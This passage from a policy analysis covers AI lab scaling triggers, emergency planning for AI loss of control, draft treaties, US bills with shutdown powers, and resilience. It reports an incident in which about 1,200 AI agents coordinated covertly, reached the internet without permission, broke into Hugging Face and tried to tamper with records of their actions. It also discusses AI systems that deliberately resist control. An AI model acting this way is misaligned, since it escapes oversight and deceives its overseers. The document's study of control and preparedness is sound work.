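where s is the speed-up from the new model. At the same speed-up, Anthropic's 14-day wait costs less than five days and a 90-day wait costs 30. If the new model made work ten times as fast, a 60-day wait would cost 54 days. The wait is therefore cheap when AI adds little and expensive when it adds a lot, which is a useful property in a limit on recursive self-improvement. A single delay of six weeks works differently. It moves later dates back but does not slow progress afterwards.

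The wait is useful only if somebody uses it to examine the model. Fourteen days is about enough for METR to measure a time horizon. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. A law would also have to define "much stronger", or a lab could avoid the wait by introducing a series of slightly stronger models.

Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks it would be infeasible, would sacrifice large benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. In an essay published in September, he had called on companies to admit evaluators, democratic governments to work with industry on the pace of AI, and the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic adopted the first measure on its own and has since begun working with evaluators.

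### A limit based on predicting text

On 30 November, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Like Anthropic's policy, the proposal is an if-then commitment, but it would bind several labs at once.

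The suggested measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If a model gives every correct next word a probability of one-quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Researchers usually track the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

Labs can measure perplexity with little compute while they are still training a model, and it reflects improvements in algorithms, which the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations does not. It is also unlikely to become too easy for models the way benchmarks have.

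It can also change abruptly. In November OpenAI published the loss of its base models (models that have had only pretraining) on unseen text from its own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculated from these data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Scaling laws, the formulas for predicting loss from the size of a training run, would have suggested a slowdown. The sevenfold figure is not comparable with the 1.9 for Anthropic, because a given fall in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in ability. But a limit set at the start of 2026 from the old trend would have been reached years earlier than expected.

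Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, released the company's perplexity figures on 4 December and offered to work with OpenAI on measurement. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most serious because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. A lab close to the limit could stop improving its base model and still make the finished model much more capable, including in dangerous ways.

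Anthropic would presumably rather not adopt a rival's measure, but the objection is sound. Anthropic's own index has a different weakness, since METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. Labs could use both measures and act when either reaches its limit, which would make gaming harder but cause more false alarms. A trigger that measures the wrong variable can still do harm, as the 2009 pandemic declaration did by ignoring severity.

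### Recklessness, regulatory capture and rewritten triggers

Critics have attacked the labs from opposite sides, some because they think the labs are going much too fast. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement because Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals, while playing down the danger to investors. He also notes that the company won't slow down alone and has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, which makes any delay expensive. He thinks self-improvement at the pace METR's figures suggest would probably kill everyone.

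Amodei replies that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that a careful company at the frontier can lead the others to adopt better practices. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But every leading lab can give the same reply, and if each continues because the others will, none of them will stop, however worried they are. In its policy, Anthropic recognises this problem and concludes that outside bodies should judge all the leading developers. This is a good argument for a law, but it does not make the current pace any safer.

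David Sacks, who advises President Trump, made the opposite complaint. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that established companies want rules that protect them from competition. The charge has some merit, because a large lab can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a new company can. It applies less well to the waiting period, since a lab that must wait before using its best model gives competitors time to catch up. Anthropic has also said that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call in September to slow down, but their support doesn't rebut the charge because they run large labs too.

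The third charge is that labs rewrite their triggers when the triggers become inconvenient. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and changed the definition of the threshold for automated research in three of them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses the company of abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if it would be dangerous. Karnofsky, who had done much to promote if-then commitments, supported the change. He now thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals.

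Karnofsky's position has some merit. Anthropic wrote its first thresholds before anyone had measured AI's effect on research, and a company that can't correct a bad definition will either follow it rigidly or ignore it. Anthropic recorded each change and gave reasons. In November it also decided that it had met the threshold under the new wording, which it would hardly have done if it only wanted to avoid meeting the threshold.

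But the change to the required response mattered more than the changes to the threshold itself. The 2023 policy required a lab that reached a new level without adequate safeguards to pause. The 2026 policy requires the lab to carry out a plan and publish reports, but lets it continue in the meantime. That makes it easier for the lab to admit that it has met the threshold.

The policy is meant to restrain the same people who can change it. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. Since April the Trust has been able to demand outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers, which is a real improvement, but it cannot veto a new threshold. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the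 evidence, and Mowshowitz agrees. Legislators could then see whether the determination in November was right, but a subpoena wouldn't prevent Anthropic from changing the threshold.

A notice period would be a simpler safeguard. Anthropic can now publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so it can weaken a trigger without warning. If a weaker version took effect only after, say, six months' notice, the company could still correct mistakes but could not avoid a threshold that its models were about to reach.

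## Plans and draft laws for an AI emergency

The leading AI labs have published plans for what they will do if a model crosses a dangerous threshold, though they keep revising them. Governments have long had plans for floods and epidemics but have done much less to plan for a model that escapes a lab's control. In 2026 researchers proposed ways to prepare for such an emergency, and members of Congress drafted several bills. Congress had passed none of them by early December.

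### Planning by capability

Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and harm, then prepare for those at the top. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this fails for AI because nobody can estimate the likelihoods well. They propose capability-based planning, which defence and disaster agencies already use. Planners write a varied set of scenarios without asking which is most likely, and work out what the government would need to be able to do in each. An ability that helps in many scenarios is worth having even if none of them happens as written.

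Of 15 scenarios once used for American national planning, 12 were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that officials drew from them. To avoid a similar bias, the team chose three two-way distinctions for each of four kinds of crisis (cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control and concentration of power) and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the distinctions are whether anyone intends the harm, whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acts without human approval.

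A capability pairs an action with a target, such as cutting off a deployed model. Raters judge each capability in each scenario on five criteria:

- **Applicable:** the scenario creates a need for it.
- **Deployable:** a competent government could do it in time without special preparation.
- **Necessary:** it has no realistic substitute, so the response fails without it.
- **Effectiveness:** from 1 (no noticeable difference) to 3 (it changes the course of the crisis).
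- **Externalities:** from 1 (it costs only money and effort) to 3 (it does harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the risk).

Suppose criminals get past a popular model's safeguards and start attacking hospitals on a Monday, and investigators trace the attacks to the model on Wednesday. To rate the capability to order the developer to take the model offline, raters look for the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know to act, and the order could still reach its target. In this case, they judge an order given on Wednesday.

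The capability is applicable. It scores 2 for effectiveness if the attackers can switch to a weaker model that anyone can download. It isn't necessary if the developer could block the attackers' accounts instead. It also scores 2 for externalities, because many businesses would lose a tool they rely on. Officials can't deploy it without preparation if they would need weeks to find a legal basis for the order.

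The government then applies a decision rule. Under a "no-regret" rule, an applicable capability passes if its effectiveness is at least 2 and its externalities are at most 2. This capability passes that rule but fails a stricter one that requires an effectiveness of 3. It would pass both if the attackers had no other model to use. A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes.

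In a pilot with 28 scenarios, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. The exception was the strict rule, under which cutting off deployed models ranked first, passing in nine scenarios (32 per cent), while mobilising institutions passed in only one (4 per cent).

If a larger panel agreed, a government could start improving coordination before deciding how likely each disaster is. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis, which costs little. But the counting method favours coordination, because coordination helps at least somewhat in most crises and harms few people. A government that worked down the ranking and stopped early could still lack a way to turn off a model, even if its crisis committee was well run.

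The loss-of-control scenarios show why that would matter. In some of them, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team rated were useful and had no substitute. If a response needs all 12, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of being ready, the chance of having them all is

0.9¹² ≈ 0.28.

Making one of them certain raises this only to 0.31, so a government gains little until it has prepared nearly all of them.

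These results are tentative. The five researchers assigned the ratings themselves, covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, and rated each at most twice. They also assumed a generic competent government, so the ratings do not measure how ready any real government is. The method can identify the need for a power, such as one to shut down models, but not what should trigger its use.

### What governments already have

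Mengesha and colleagues report that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away, or that officials think less likely than once in 100,000 years. The likelihood threshold may not exclude many severe AI risks, since some forecasts put them far above it. The two-year limit is a bigger problem for capabilities that arrive early. If officials expect a capability in three years and it arrives in one, the assessment will have left it out for the whole year they had to prepare.

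Britain also assesses its ability to respond, and in 2026 it reviewed all 23 of its national response capabilities. It could fairly easily add AI scenarios to that review, but no department is responsible for working out what an AI emergency would require.

China's written plans go further. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes a national emergency plan from February 2025 that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September sort incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity. They cover prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, the same phases China uses for other disasters.

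Chinese officials therefore have the advantage of an existing emergency system. But listing AI in a national plan does not by itself provide people who can contain a runaway model, just as Britain's finished flu bill did not provide laboratories. Most of China's current AI rules concern harmful content and ordinary security faults. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers adopt frontier safety policies, which set out the safeguards needed for each dangerous capability.

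*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the US government needed clearer responsibilities for each agency, formal plans and regular drills. It also recommended inspectors inside AI companies and a hotline staffed by people who could recognise an AI emergency. One of its scenarios begins with models that make a company's research two to three times as fast. Two years later, METR estimated a speedup of roughly that size at Anthropic.

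*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, found similar gaps among governments and companies generally. It reported that detection depended mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking, and that nobody had set a clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

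Two governments that define loss of control differently could disagree about whether to respond to an incident at all. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately on hacking tests. Instead, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their own actions. OpenAI had lost control of them in the ordinary sense of the words, but probably not under the definition in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

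Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to two kinds of incident. In an accidental one, such as many AI systems competing for the same resources faster than people can follow, an automatic circuit-breaker can stop the process, much as a stock exchange halts trading after a sharp fall. An AI system that deliberately resists control can adapt, so officials need increasingly strong measures that they authorise step by step, possibly going as far as shutting down networks or power supplies. The division is sensible, but officials may not know in the first hours which kind of incident they face. A circuit-breaker is the safer first step if they can quickly reverse it.

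### Treaties that wait for a crisis

An AI model can run in one country and do harm in another, so some responses need international agreement. Chatham House recommends that governments negotiate "off-the-shelf" treaties before a crisis and decide later whether to adopt them. This should make the early talks easier, because agreeing on a draft would not yet bind anyone. Each draft would include the main obligations, the technical language and an outline of enforcement. The rest would be written as modules, so that negotiators could keep the parts that suited the actual crisis.

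Its main example is the phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Countries adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016 as an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. An American-led group had drafted an amendment years earlier, so a text was ready once there was political support. Informal talks had also let governments explore positions without committing themselves.

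Kigali is better evidence that a draft can survive a long wait than that it can work in an emergency. HFCs are greenhouse gases that warm the climate over decades, and no sudden disaster forced the decision. Countries also had to ratify the amendment, which came into force in January 2019, more than two years after its adoption. The United States ratified it only in 2022.

The Montreal Protocol has a faster procedure, called an "adjustment", for tightening limits on chemicals it already covers. Members must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limits bind every member about six months after formal notice, without fresh ratification. In 1987 the members agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. As scientific evidence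 of ozone damage grew, they decided in 1990 to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996.

An AI treaty with this procedure could tighten a limit on training runs within months if a capability arrived early. Countries would first have to ratify the basic treaty, which might take years, and accept that a later vote could bind them against their will. The United States and China would be reluctant to give other countries that power over their leading companies. The Montreal Protocol's members also had substitutes for the chemicals they gave up, while a country that limits its best AI models may have no substitute for them.

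### The American bills

Members of Congress proposed several emergency powers in the second half of 2026. A bill from Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, July 2026). A Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models, impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, September 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but the full House had not voted on any of them by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

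*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three most serious proposals on 4 December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
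| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Government approval needed before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to set and keep to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities, or to maintain a given level of human oversight. These requirements could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research, and might also support waiting periods like those Anthropic's chief executive has proposed. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, so the bill covers the period when the harm of 2026 occurred.

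The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five times in that period, growing 32-fold. A bill passed in January 2027 would take full effect in July 2028. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can, by mid-2028, do research projects that take people months.

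Starting with the emergency power is sensible because it needs little preparation. But for the first 18 months, the secretary would have to use it without most of the evaluators who are supposed to supply the evidence. Congress could reduce this problem by funding staff immediately. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) points out that CAISI has a yearly budget of roughly $10 million, while the FDA's oversight of drugs costs $2.1 billion.

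AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting. California requires a company to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Mengesha and colleagues object that reporting laws assume somebody in government can trace, contain and repair whatever a company reports. A prompt report is of limited use if the recipient has no power to act and no one to contact for help.

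The federal bills would provide some of that power, but only if Congress passes them. Until then, officials cannot use them, just as officials could not use the US Treasury's 2008 bank-rescue memo without new law.

### Deadlines with a default

Even after a law passes, an agency may take years to write the detailed rules. Senator Mark Kelly's framework for AI would give experts six months to define hazard levels and the safeguards for each. Kornbluh recommends default rules that take effect if an agency misses its deadline, and cites the American law on hazardous waste as a precedent.

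Congress had reason to doubt that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would meet deadlines. A 1976 law gave the agency 18 months to issue its main rules on hazardous waste, and it took about three and a half years. In the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, Congress told the EPA to set standards for treating these wastes before companies put them in or on the ground. The deadlines ran from November 1986 to May 1990.

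The default depended on which deadline the EPA missed. If it was late with standards for solvents and dioxins, or if any listed wastes still had no standards at the final deadline, companies could no longer dispose of those wastes on land. Lawyers call this a "hard hammer". Two deadlines in 1988 and 1989 had a milder default, called a "soft hammer", under which companies could still use landfills that met stricter design requirements, but only if they certified that no practical treatment was available.

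The EPA met the deadlines backed by the hard hammer. It issued the solvent and dioxin standards just before they were due, and it finished the last set on the final deadline, 8 May 1990. By the 1988 and 1989 deadlines, it had completed standards for only some of the wastes, so the soft hammer applied to the others.

One part of the same law had no hammer. When the EPA listed a new waste after 1984, it had six months to decide on standards, but nothing happened automatically if it missed the deadline. It fell years behind, and an environmental group sued. The comparison with the deadlines that had hammers isn't perfect, because the EPA may have neglected the new wastes precisely to meet those deadlines. It is still fair evidence that a default changes what an agency does first.

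The hammers also gave companies a reason to want the EPA to finish its rules. A company that expects strict rules usually benefits from delay, but under the 1984 law it could lose the use of a landfill if the EPA was late. The EU has done the opposite with its AI rules for high-risk uses. When technical standards were late, legislators postponed the companies' duties.

An AI law could use the same device. For example, if the regulator had not published safety standards within six months, no developer could release a model more capable than those already on sale. This ban would also have to cover internal use, or a lab could keep building and using stronger models while it waited.

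Legislators must also be willing to let the default take effect. If it threatens to stop a whole industry, companies will lobby for its repeal, and a legislature can change the date, as the EU did six days before its high-risk rules were due. Tight deadlines can also produce bad rules. In 1992 a federal appeals court threw out parts of the EPA's final set of rules, partly because they let companies dilute some wastes instead of treating them properly. The soft hammer was milder, but the EPA let it take effect for many wastes, so a legislature can't expect a mild default to produce finished rules on time.

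### Abuse of emergency powers

A government that can shut down a model in an emergency can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes or to favour a competitor. The June order against Anthropic, which officials issued without publishing their evidence, makes this worry realistic. The American testing scheme is also still secret, and Conner notes that outsiders do not know whether it stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments.

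Capability-based planning is of little help here because its raters assume that the government is acting in good faith. In one of the four kinds of crisis, the concentration of power, the government may be the danger.

The usual safeguard is to write limits into an emergency power before anyone needs it. Chatham House wants emergency powers to begin only under defined conditions and to remain subject to courts and public scrutiny. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the limits in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised. Under that version, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written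 finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

Officials could still abuse the law despite those limits. A provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model off the market for 135 days, long enough for competitors to release something better. But officials can already act without such a law, and in June they used export controls to remove two models within hours. The July bill would have made its own procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. A company would therefore be better protected with this law than without it, unless officials gave a different reason for acting.

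### Rules written too early

An early law can also lock in a mistake. Parliament based Britain's 1990 embryo law on fertilisation, and the EU built its AI Act around products on the market. Both choices caused problems when the technology changed. People drafting emergency AI laws now could make similar mistakes.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act contains a likely example. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lets the regulator raise that threshold by rule. The summary mentions no power to lower it. If better algorithms let a dangerous model fall below the threshold, as can happen with the EU's threshold, Congress would have to pass another law to cover the model.

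A simple remedy for that problem is to let the regulator raise or lower the threshold. Montreal-style adjustments do the same for a treaty. Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act "is built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would also let states pass stronger laws, so they could go further if the federal standard were mistakenly set too low.

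Flexible rules are also easier to weaken, so legislators could require notice and a vote before a regulator loosens a limit. Plans need regular revision too. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the American planning scenarios of the mid-2000s still shaped the government's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

### The case for resilience

Some researchers would put more effort into helping society withstand AI failures of all kinds, partly because resilience is useful even against hazards that nobody has predicted. For example, a hospital that can work on paper for a week is better prepared for a cyberattack, a faulty model or a power cut.

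In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND's Brian Jackson (2026) makes an economic case for resilience. He expects accidents to be a normal result of adding unpredictable AI agents to complicated systems, so a country's net gain from AI is the benefit minus the losses from accidents. Suppose one country gets benefits of 100 a year and loses 40 to accidents, while a second starts two years later, gets the same benefits and loses only 20. After t years the first has gained 60t and the second 80(t − 2), so the second catches up eight years after the first started. This supports spending on resilience even if a government cares only about competition. The argument works only if the accidents are survivable, and Jackson limits it to futures between great abundance and human extinction.

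Gruetzemacher extends the case to the worst incidents. Governments can harden power stations and other equipment so that an AI system cannot take them over, for instance with shutdown switches that only a person can operate. They can also stockpile food and medicine, because officials are more likely to shut down a network to contain an AI system if they know that people will not starve as a result. Governments can start on both measures without persuading anyone to slow AI development, which makes these measures easier to agree on than most of the American bills.

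Chan and colleagues give the main reason not to rely on resilience alone. They calculate that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI fully automates its own research, historical returns to research effort continue, and nothing else gets in the way. Some defences could speed up too, particularly in computer security, but others depend on factories and people. For example, AI might help design a vaccine as quickly as a virus, but health workers would still have to vaccinate people one at a time while the virus spread by itself.

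Their own recommendation includes resilience, as they want governments to find out how far labs have automated their research, develop ways to slow or steer it, and prepare society for the effects, all before the acceleration begins. How much resilience can achieve depends mostly on the time available. If change comes slowly, most of the benefit will come from stronger hospitals, networks and supply chains. If it comes quickly, governments will also need the legal power to stop a model while those defences are unfinished. Drafting that law costs far less than strengthening an electricity grid, so uncertainty about the pace is a poor reason to put it off.
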